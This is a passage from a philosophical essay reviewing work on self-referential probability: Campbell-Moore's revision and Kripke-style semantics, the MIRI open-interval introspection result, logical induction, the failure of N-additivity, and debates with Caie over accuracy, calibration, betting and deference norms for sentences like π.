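Every sentence now gets a probability, even one that changes its truth value only at stages 3, 9, 27 and so on, so that the share of finite stages at which it is true keeps swinging between at least 2/3 and at most 1/3. But the probability depends on the ultrafilter, and some ultrafilters give silly results. For example, λ would get 0 or 1 if samples of even-numbered stages were enough. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore consider requiring that samples made up of long unbroken runs of stages count as enough. This restores Convention T and gives 2/3 to a sentence that repeats the pattern true, true, false forever. They also want to ignore the early stages, where the list of truths still lacks plain truths such as the one about "0 = 0" above. Under Herzberger's rule for limits, the whole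 sequence eventually repeats one enormously long cycle, and they find it most attractive philosophically to give equal weight to the stages of one such cycle. This is less arbitrary than repeatedly choosing a new limit, but it still leaves many ultrafilters to choose from.

### From frequencies to beliefs

These shares measure how a sentence behaves when we keep re-evaluating it, which Campbell-Moore calls its semantic probability. They are not degrees of belief. Suppose a fair coin lands heads. Nothing about the coin changes from stage to stage, so "heads" holds at every stage and has probability 1 from the first revision on, but someone waiting for the result should have credence 1/2. The shares also can't represent two agents who disagree about the coin. Still, Campbell-Moore and her co-authors suggest that credences should perhaps be weighted averages of semantic probabilities, in which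 case someone who knew the semantic probability of λ would have credence 1/2 in it.

To model belief directly, Campbell-Moore applies the revision process to a probabilistic modal structure. Each world now has its own list of truths and its own probabilities. The next probability of a sentence at a world is the total weight that the agent there gives to the worlds where the sentence is true at the current stage. Within a few revisions, ordinary sentences, such as those about the urn, get the same probabilities as in the Kripke-style semantics.

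This is the same round of evaluation that produced the sets of probability functions in the previous section, so if π starts with probability 0 at all three worlds of the urn, its probability alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The agent who had the set {0, 1} now assigns 0 and 1 in turn.

"The probability of π is 0 or 1" is a closed property, so π must have probability 0 or 1 at the limit. Convention T can also fail badly. In the omniscient structure, whenever one of λ and "λ is true" has probability 1, the other has 0, and this remains so at the limit. Campbell-Moore also describes a limit rule that takes a kind of long-run average, which gives λ and π probability 1/2 and restores Convention T. But the averaging rule ignores most relations between sentences, so she has to require separately that the list of truths be consistent. She prefers the rule about closed properties because it needs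 only one condition. If the aim is to say what someone should believe about π, I would think that too weak a reason to reject averaging, except that averaging has its own flaw, since it gives π a probability of 1/2 when no stage did.

In the possible-worlds version, if the structure is introspective, the introspection principles that Campbell-Moore reworded with a truth predicate hold from the second revision onwards. Both "it is true that the probability of π is at least 1/2" and the agent's certainty of that claim depend on the probability of π one stage earlier, so they always match. The original wording instead compares the current probability of π with the agent's certainty, which reflects the previous stage, and for π these are always opposite. The reworded negative half is also stronger here than in the Kripke-style semantics, because exactly one of A and "not A" is true at these stages.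 The same rewording makes a version of self-trust consistent.

### Introspection for open intervals

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász also keep probabilism, but they weaken introspection rather than reword it. Their paper came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable. Campbell-Moore remarks that the four have a background in computer science and believe self-referential probabilities might have a role in developing artificial intelligence.

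Their principle is that if an agent's credence in A lies strictly between a and b, she is certain that it does. (The numbers a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers credences of exactly 0 and 1.) They prove that some coherent assignment satisfies the principle for every sentence.

Her credence in π must be exactly 1/2. If it were above 1/2, she would be certain that it was, and so certain that π is false. If it were below 1/2, she would be certain of that, and so certain of π. She is certain that her credence lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, but she does not know it exactly, because she has credence 1/2 that it is at least 1/2 and credence 1/2 that it is below.

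This solution costs her N-additivity. Let ε be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of ε is below 1".

1. Suppose her credence in ε is below 1. Then she is certain that it is below 1, which is to say that she is certain of ε. So her credence in ε is 1 after all.
2. Since ε is equivalent to "the probability of ε is below 1", she is certain of that too.
3. Her credence in ε is above 1 − 1/(n + 1) for every number n, so for each n she is certain that it is. Let F(n) be "the probability of ε is at most 1 − 1/(n + 1)". Her credence in F(n) is 0.
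4. "F(0) or ... or F(n)" is equivalent to F(n), its weakest part, so every such finite disjunction has credence 0.
5. But if the probability of ε is below 1, it is at most 1 − 1/(n + 1) for some n. So "some number is F" is equivalent to ε and has credence 1.

N-additivity requires the credence in step 5 to be the limit of the credences in step 4, but the credence in step 5 is 1 and those in step 4 are all 0. The agent is certain, wrongly, that her credence in ε is less than 1, when it is exactly 1. For any given positive amount, she is also certain that her credence falls short of 1 by less than that amount.

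Logical induction, a later approach from computer science, avoids some of this by attaching dates to credences. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable reasoner whose credences are prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from the prices. For each day n, there is a sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2". If the prices of these sentences were repeatedly well below 1/2, a trader could profit by buying shares, since the sentences would be true. If the prices were repeatedly well above 1/2, she could profit by selling, since the sentences would be false. So the prices tend to 1/2, and any remaining differences are too small or too irregular to exploit. Once day n is over, anyone can look up the price and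 check whether that day's sentence was true, but this is never possible for π, which has no date.

### How bad is the loss of N-additivity?

Revision sequences have the same problem as the open intervals. A share of finitely many stages obeys N-additivity, but N-additivity is not a closed property, and Campbell-Moore proves that it fails at every limit stage. Her example is McGee's sentence γ with "true" in place of "certain". The limit gives probability 1 to each of "γ is true", "it is true that γ is true", and every longer sentence of this kind, but also to the claim that not all of them hold.

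The same problem appears in Leitgeb's two axiom systems from 2012. The first includes N-additivity, and Convention T to within any chosen margin of error. Each of its theorems holds from some point onwards after every limit, but McGee's argument applies to the system, so no single stage can satisfy all of them. The second system describes the limits, and has Convention T exactly but not N-additivity.

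Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, reach a similar result for belief, without a truth predicate. They compare two systems in which everything provable has probability 1. The first has only the ordinary addition rule, and a revision sequence gives it an interpretation whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second adds N-additivity. It is consistent, but for some property, one can prove in it that each particular number has the property and also that some number lacks it. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the first system, noting that Bruno de Finetti and others doubted infinite addition rules for credences long ago.

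Even the recommended system allows little self-knowledge. Bas van Fraassen thought it uncontroversial that, conditional on one's credence in A being r, one's credence in A should be r. Cieśliński and colleagues show that this principle cannot be an axiom, again using a sentence such as ε, which is equivalent to "my probability is below 1". Conditional on ε having probability 1, the principle requires credence 1 in ε, but on that condition ε is false. So "ε has probability 1" must have probability 0. That claim is equivalent to "not ε", so ε has probability 1. But we have now proved "ε has probability 1", so it must have probability 1, which contradicts its having probability 0. One modest principle survives: anyone who is certain that she is certain of A is certain of A.

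One could also keep an infinite addition rule by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Campbell-Moore and her co-authors have a version of their sampling method that does this. If we start with an empty list, "It is not true that 0 = 0" holds only at the first stage, and in this version it can have an infinitesimal probability rather than 0. These probabilities obey an addition rule for infinite families of any size, but the sums are not ordinary limits, so this rule replaces N-additivity rather than preserving it.

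N-additivity is demanding even where no sentence is about its own probability. Suppose a coherent agent is certain of elementary arithmetic and satisfies N-additivity. If some number is F, she is certain of an instance, and so of "some number is F". If none is, she gives credence 0 to every finite disjunction of instances, and so to "some number is F". Repeating this reasoning from simple sentences up to complex ones shows that she is certain of every truth of arithmetic. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this to show that no such formula can define the agent's credences over the whole language. The prices in logical induction do converge to coherent probabilities, and because a computer program generates the prices, a formula of arithmetic can define those probabilities. So they can't satisfy N-additivity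 either.

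## What a rational agent should believe about such sentences

The theories above describe credences that someone *could* have in π. Showing that a rational agent would have them, or would obey the probability axioms at all, requires an argument about what makes credences good. Two such arguments are especially influential. One is that coherent credences are more accurate than incoherent ones, and the other is that they are safer to bet with. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argues that both arguments count against probabilism when applied to π. The second half of Campbell-Moore's thesis is largely a reply to him.

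Both mostly discuss an agent who knows her own credences and has no relevant doubts about the rest of the world. She only has to decide what credences to have in π and "not π".

### Accuracy

In his 1998 accuracy argument, James Joyce assigns 1 to truths and 0 to falsehoods, and measures how far credences are from those values. A common measure is the sum of the squared gaps. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in "heads" and also 0.6 in "not heads". However the coin lands, her error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5 it would have been 0.5 either way, so she can tell without looking at the coin that she could have done better. Every incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set however things turn out, but no coherent set is less accurate than another set in every case.

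An agent with credence 1/2 in π and 1 in "not π" is incoherent, and the rival pair is 1/4 and 3/4. If π is true, the incoherent pair has an error of 5/4 and the rival 9/8. If π is false, the errors are 1/4 and 1/8. The rival has the smaller error in both cases, but the agent can't reduce her error by switching to it. While her credence in π is 1/2, π is false and her error is 1/4. If she switched to the rival pair, π would become true and her error would be 9/8.

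Caie therefore proposes that she should compare credences only by the errors they would have if she held them. By that rule, the best pair is 1/2 in π and 1 in "not π". A credence in π of 1/2 or more makes π false and a lower one makes it true, so her credence is always at least 1/2 away from π's truth value, a squared error of at least 1/4. At a credence of exactly 1/2, π is false, so being certain of "not π" adds no error and the total is 1/4. The best coherent pair, 1/2 and 1/2, has a total error of 1/2, so the incoherent agent is more accurate.

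### What else Caie's rule requires

Campbell-Moore's case against the rule consists mainly of examples where it leads to stranger results.

Maximizing accuracy can require negative credences. Take a sentence that is true exactly if the agent's credence in it lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. Any credence in that range makes the sentence true, but is more than 1/2 away from the truth value, 1. Any other credence makes it false, so the best choice is the one closest to 0, which is −1/4. Stipulating that credences run from 0 to 1 would rule this out, but the ordinary accuracy argument doesn't need that stipulation, because a negative credence is normally further from the truth value than 0 is.

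The rule can also require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. Benja Fallenstein gave Campbell-Moore the example of π and "π or ⊥", where ⊥ is a contradiction. (The thesis prints a tautology instead, but the equivalence needs a contradiction.) The agent should have credence 1/2 in π, which makes both sentences false, and credence 0 in the longer one. Her credence in π can't drop below 1/2 without making π true, but her credence in the longer sentence doesn't affect whether π is true. Philosophers who assign credences to sets of possible worlds, as many do, can't describe this agent.

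A third example concerns introspection. Let θ be equivalent to "the probability of θ is at most 1/2". The best credence in θ is exactly 1/2, since a lower credence makes θ true and a higher one makes it false, and either is further from θ's truth value than 1/2 is. The agent's credence in θ is then at most 1/2, and introspection requires her to be certain of that. But θ is equivalent to that very claim, and her credence in θ is only 1/2. This bears on Caie's other argument against probabilism, that it conflicts with introspection. Campbell-Moore made the point in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie* (2015), where, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, she concludes that the failure of introspection is not due to probabilism.

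The example assumes that the agent has the same credence in θ as in "the probability of θ is at most 1/2", but as we have just seen, Caie's rule doesn't guarantee this. If her credences in the two may differ, the rule gives her credence 1/2 in θ and 1 in the other sentence, so she does introspect. Caie could therefore escape this example by accepting the result of the previous one.

Finally, the rule's verdict depends on how we measure error. Let κ be true exactly if one of two conditions holds: her credence in κ is at most 0.5, or it is at most 0.6 and her credence in "not κ" is at least 0.2. Two pairs of credences compete, and κ is true under both:

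| Credence in κ | Credence in "not κ" | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The first pair is best if we add up the plain gaps, and the second if we square them. One might exclude plain gaps, because they are not strictly proper: someone with credence 0.6 in heads would expect a smaller error from credence 1. Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, derive strict propriety, for additive and continuous measures, from a simple constraint based on a passage in Frank Ramsey. But this wouldn't settle the matter. The logarithmic measure, which adds up −ln of the credence in each truth and −ln of 1 minus the credence in each falsehood, is strictly proper too, and it favours the first pair. (The thesis lists it as agreeing with squared error here, but the arithmetic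 comes out the other way.)

A general theorem underlies these examples. Given mild assumptions about the measure and a rich enough language, for any pair of credences close enough to the truth values 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, there is a sentence for which Caie's rule requires exactly those credences in the sentence and its negation. So we can't replace the probability axioms with a somewhat weaker set that the credences required by the rule would always satisfy.

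These examples seem to show drawbacks of Caie's rule rather than refute it. Caie set out to show that rationality sometimes requires incoherence, and he could accept more of it than he claimed. His rule gives the same results as the ordinary argument where truth doesn't depend on credence, so the problems arise only for sentences like π. The ordinary argument also has a problem with measures, since different measures can favour different rivals to the same incoherent credences. Campbell-Moore lists possible responses, such as arguing for a single measure or letting the right measure vary with the agent and the context. But the examples show how much one has to give up for the rule, so it is worth asking why anyone should accept it.

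### Calibration, and whose credences count

Caie's best defence of the rule comes from the discussion of another argument. His *Calibration and Probabilism* (2014) argues against van Fraassen's defence of probabilism in *Calibration* (1983). The thesis mentions Caie's paper in its introduction but has no chapter on it. Mahtani sets out the dispute in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (2014).

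Credences are calibrated if they match frequencies. Someone with credence 1/4 in each card of a pack being a diamond is calibrated, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds. If she has an opinion about only one card, only a credence of 0 or 1 could match. So van Fraassen lets us add similar claims, such as claims about other cards, and give each the same credence. Her credences are calibratable if adding such claims can make them match the frequencies as closely as we like. The probability axioms follow from his principle that she is irrational if one can work out a priori that credences like hers are not calibratable when she holds them.

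Caie applies the principle to a sentence that is true exactly if Annie's credence in its truth is below 1/2. Annie is certain of this equivalence. If her credence is 0.3, about 30% of similar sentences would have to be true to match it. But a sentence counts as similar only if its truth depends on her credence in the same way and she also has credence 0.3 in it, so all the similar sentences are true. If her credence is 1/2 or more, they are all false, so the proportion of true sentences never matches her credence.

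Annie is therefore irrational whatever her credence, although she may be coherent. Caie thinks this violates the principle that "ought" implies "can", and he rejects van Fraassen's norm. According to Mahtani, Caie also shows that Annie violates the norm if she has any credence above 0 in the equivalence, so being slightly less sure of it doesn't help her. A supporter of calibration could adopt the weaker norm that one should get as close to the frequencies as possible, but in some cases this again requires incoherence.

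Mahtani suggests instead asking whether the credences could match the frequencies in any situation, including ones where Annie doesn't have those credences. She compares this to Roy Sorensen's blindspots, such as "Annie has no beliefs", which is consistent although Annie can't truly believe it. Mahtani thinks we should judge a set of beliefs by whether its content is consistent.

In comments on her post, Caie agrees that this is the best way to save the argument, and adds that the same move would save the accuracy and betting arguments. But he worries that the move lacks motivation. If accuracy or calibration is a goal, an agent should care how well she would do with these credences, not how well they do in the abstract. If it isn't a goal, he asks why it matters at all. He also uses the blindspots to support his own side. It is irrational to believe "it is raining and I don't believe that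 it is", although the sentence is consistent, apparently because the believer herself could not be right. Caie admits that this is far from decisive, but it does put the burden of proof on his opponents.

### Judging by the credences one has now

Campbell-Moore's alternative keeps accuracy as a goal. She agrees with Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein that credences should fit the world, and that making the world fit one's credences does not count as a success. So an agent should use her *current* credences to estimate how inaccurate each candidate is, instead of asking how inaccurate it would be if she adopted it.

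Suppose an agent currently has credence 1/3 in π and 2/3 in "not π". Under Caie's rule, she should change these to 1/2 and 1. On Campbell-Moore's account, she reasons that π is true because her current credence in it is below 1/2, so the most accurate credences are 1 in π and 0 in "not π".

A more familiar way to make the estimate is to weight the possible errors by one's own credences. If the measure of error is strictly proper, every coherent agent then expects to do best by keeping her current credences. Campbell-Moore rejects this method because of Sophie, an agent who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads. Sophie counts as rational by this method because she is coherent, and the method doesn't account for the fact that the credences she is so wrong about are her own.

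On Campbell-Moore's method, no single credence in π is the best one for an agent who already has it. If the agent's credence is below 1/2, the best credence is 1, and if it is 1/2 or higher, the best credence is 0. Replacing the agent's credence with the best one is the same step that generates the revision sequences of the previous section.

This meets Caie's challenge about motivation, because the agent still aims at accuracy. But she can foresee that following the advice will make her less accurate. With credences 1/3 and 2/3, her error is 8/9. If she moves to 1 and 0, π becomes false and her error rises to 2, the worst possible score for credences between 0 and 1. And if rationality requires credences that endorse themselves, anyone with a single credence in π must be irrational, which was Caie's complaint against van Fraassen.

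Campbell-Moore avoids this by replacing single-number credences with intervals or sets. Suppose we count an undecided sentence as 0 when we score the lower ends of an agent's intervals, and as 1 when we score the upper ends. The fixed points of the Kripke-style semantics are then exactly the states that do best by their own estimate. She only sketches the case for sets of credences. In the set {0, 1}, each credence is best by the estimate of the other, but she leaves open what it means to minimise a set of errors.

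### Betting

Suppose an agent bets with her credences, so that if she has credence 0.7 in A, she will buy or sell for 70p a ticket that pays £1 if A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she considers fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. For ordinary sentences, a bookie can find one exactly if her credences violate the probability axioms. With π, coherence is no protection, and a single ticket is enough:

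- If her credence x in π is at least 1/2, π is false. The bookie sells her a ticket on π for £x. It pays nothing, so she loses at least 50p.
- If x is below 1/2, π is true. The bookie buys a ticket from her for £x, and she has to pay out £1, so she loses more than 50p.

Caie suggests that an agent who can't avoid a sure loss should minimise it. Campbell-Moore shows that this can't mean minimising the loss on every combination of bets. An agent with credence 1/2 in π and 1 in "not π" loses 50p on a ticket on π and nothing on a ticket on "not π". She values the pair at £1.50, but exactly one ticket will pay £1, so she loses 50p on the pair. An agent with credence 1/2 in each loses 50p on each ticket but nothing on the pair. Each agent loses £1 in total over these three bets.

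The version that Campbell-Moore settles on as the best development of Caie's idea counts only single £1 tickets and minimises the average loss. This favours 1/2 and 1. (Patrick LaVictoire suggested minimising the largest loss, which would also permit 1/2 and 1/2. She objects that the agent would then lose money on "not π" that she could have kept.)

Minimising the average loss is the same as following Caie's accuracy rule with plain gaps. It therefore conflicts with the accuracy rule for squared gaps, as the table for κ shows. A bettor should have credences 0.5 and 0 and lose 50p in all, whereas someone who cares about squared error should have 0.6 and 0.2, which would lose her 60p. So nobody who measures accuracy by squared error can accept both of Caie's rules.

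Campbell-Moore concludes that the agent should not use her credences as her betting prices here. If the agent knows that she has credence 0 in π, she can work out that π is true, so she should pay anything up to £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if π is true. Since the payoff depends on her credence and not on the price she offers, the bookie can no longer guarantee her a loss. For "heads or π", Campbell-Moore tentatively suggests a price equal to the agent's credence in heads if her credence in π is at least 1/2, and £1 otherwise. Philosophers already had other reasons to separate betting odds from credences, for example when the size of a bet depends on whether the claim is true.

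Anyone who defines credences as betting dispositions cannot take this option. It is awkward for others too, because someone who happily pays 99p for a ticket on π seems to believe π, and it is hard to see what her credence of 0 then measures. Campbell-Moore considers letting the agent change her credences to match her prices, but then the right prices also change. She suggests that the agent should perhaps be content to bet with credences that are not her own.

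### Deferring to an expert

Deference norms require an agent to follow an expert's probabilities or the objective chances. The earlier argument against self-trust also applies to these norms. Let ξ be equivalent to "the expert's probability for ξ is below 1/2". Conditional on that claim, the agent's credence in ξ is 1, but deference requires it to be below 1/2.

This is less worrying for deference to human experts. If you know that the expert has credence 0.7 in ξ, you know that ξ is false, and it would be silly to copy the 0.7. The result is more troubling for deference to chances, as in Lewis's Principal Principle. Lewis already had difficulties with undermining chances, which leave some chance that the true chances are different. Campbell-Moore suggests that π makes all chances undermining, because chances that assigned chance 1 to being the true chances would have to satisfy introspection.

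Reflection, another deference norm, requires an agent's current credences to match her estimates of her future credences. Its defenders use Dutch book arguments, which critics say presuppose introspection. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, find that the dispute depends on whether agents who lack introspection are known to act reliably on their credences. Campbell-Moore questions a similar link between credence and action for π.

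Deference norms use conditional probabilities, which the thesis otherwise leaves aside. The conditional probability of A given B is usually defined as the probability of "A and B" divided by that of B. Campbell-Moore shows that, even without self-reference, this ratio can differ from the credence one would have in A after learning B, although people often treat the two as the same. In her example, an agent has credence 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads, and is certain that this is her credence. She therefore gives probability 0 to "I am certain of heads", so the conditional probability of that sentence given heads is also 0. But if she learned that the coin landed heads, she would become certain of heads and would give "I am certain of heads" probability 1.

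The trouble arises partly because "I am certain" refers to a different time before and after the news. With dates added, the formula correctly implies that she will still be sure she *was* uncertain. But the languages in the thesis have no dates, and Campbell-Moore thinks one should work out how to express learning in them before adding principles about it.

### Suspending judgement

Caie and Campbell-Moore both look for the best credences to have in π, whereas Bowen recommends suspending judgement. On her diagnosis, the trouble arises because an agent's credence can act as evidence for the claim it is about. Philosophers usually discuss suspension alongside outright belief and disbelief, but Bowen applies it to credences and insists that it is a determinate attitude that the agent really has.

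Like Caie, Bowen relaxes the demand that rational credences be coherent. Caie's agent has credence 1/2 in π and credence 1 in its negation, which sum to more than 1, whereas Bowen's agent has no precise credence in π. Campbell-Moore's estimates of accuracy led to a similar result.

However, Bowen doesn't recommend suspending judgement in every case. She regards both π and the "revenge" sentences about suspended judgement as cases of indeterminacy. Since they call for different attitudes, she concludes that no single attitude is right for all indeterminate matters.
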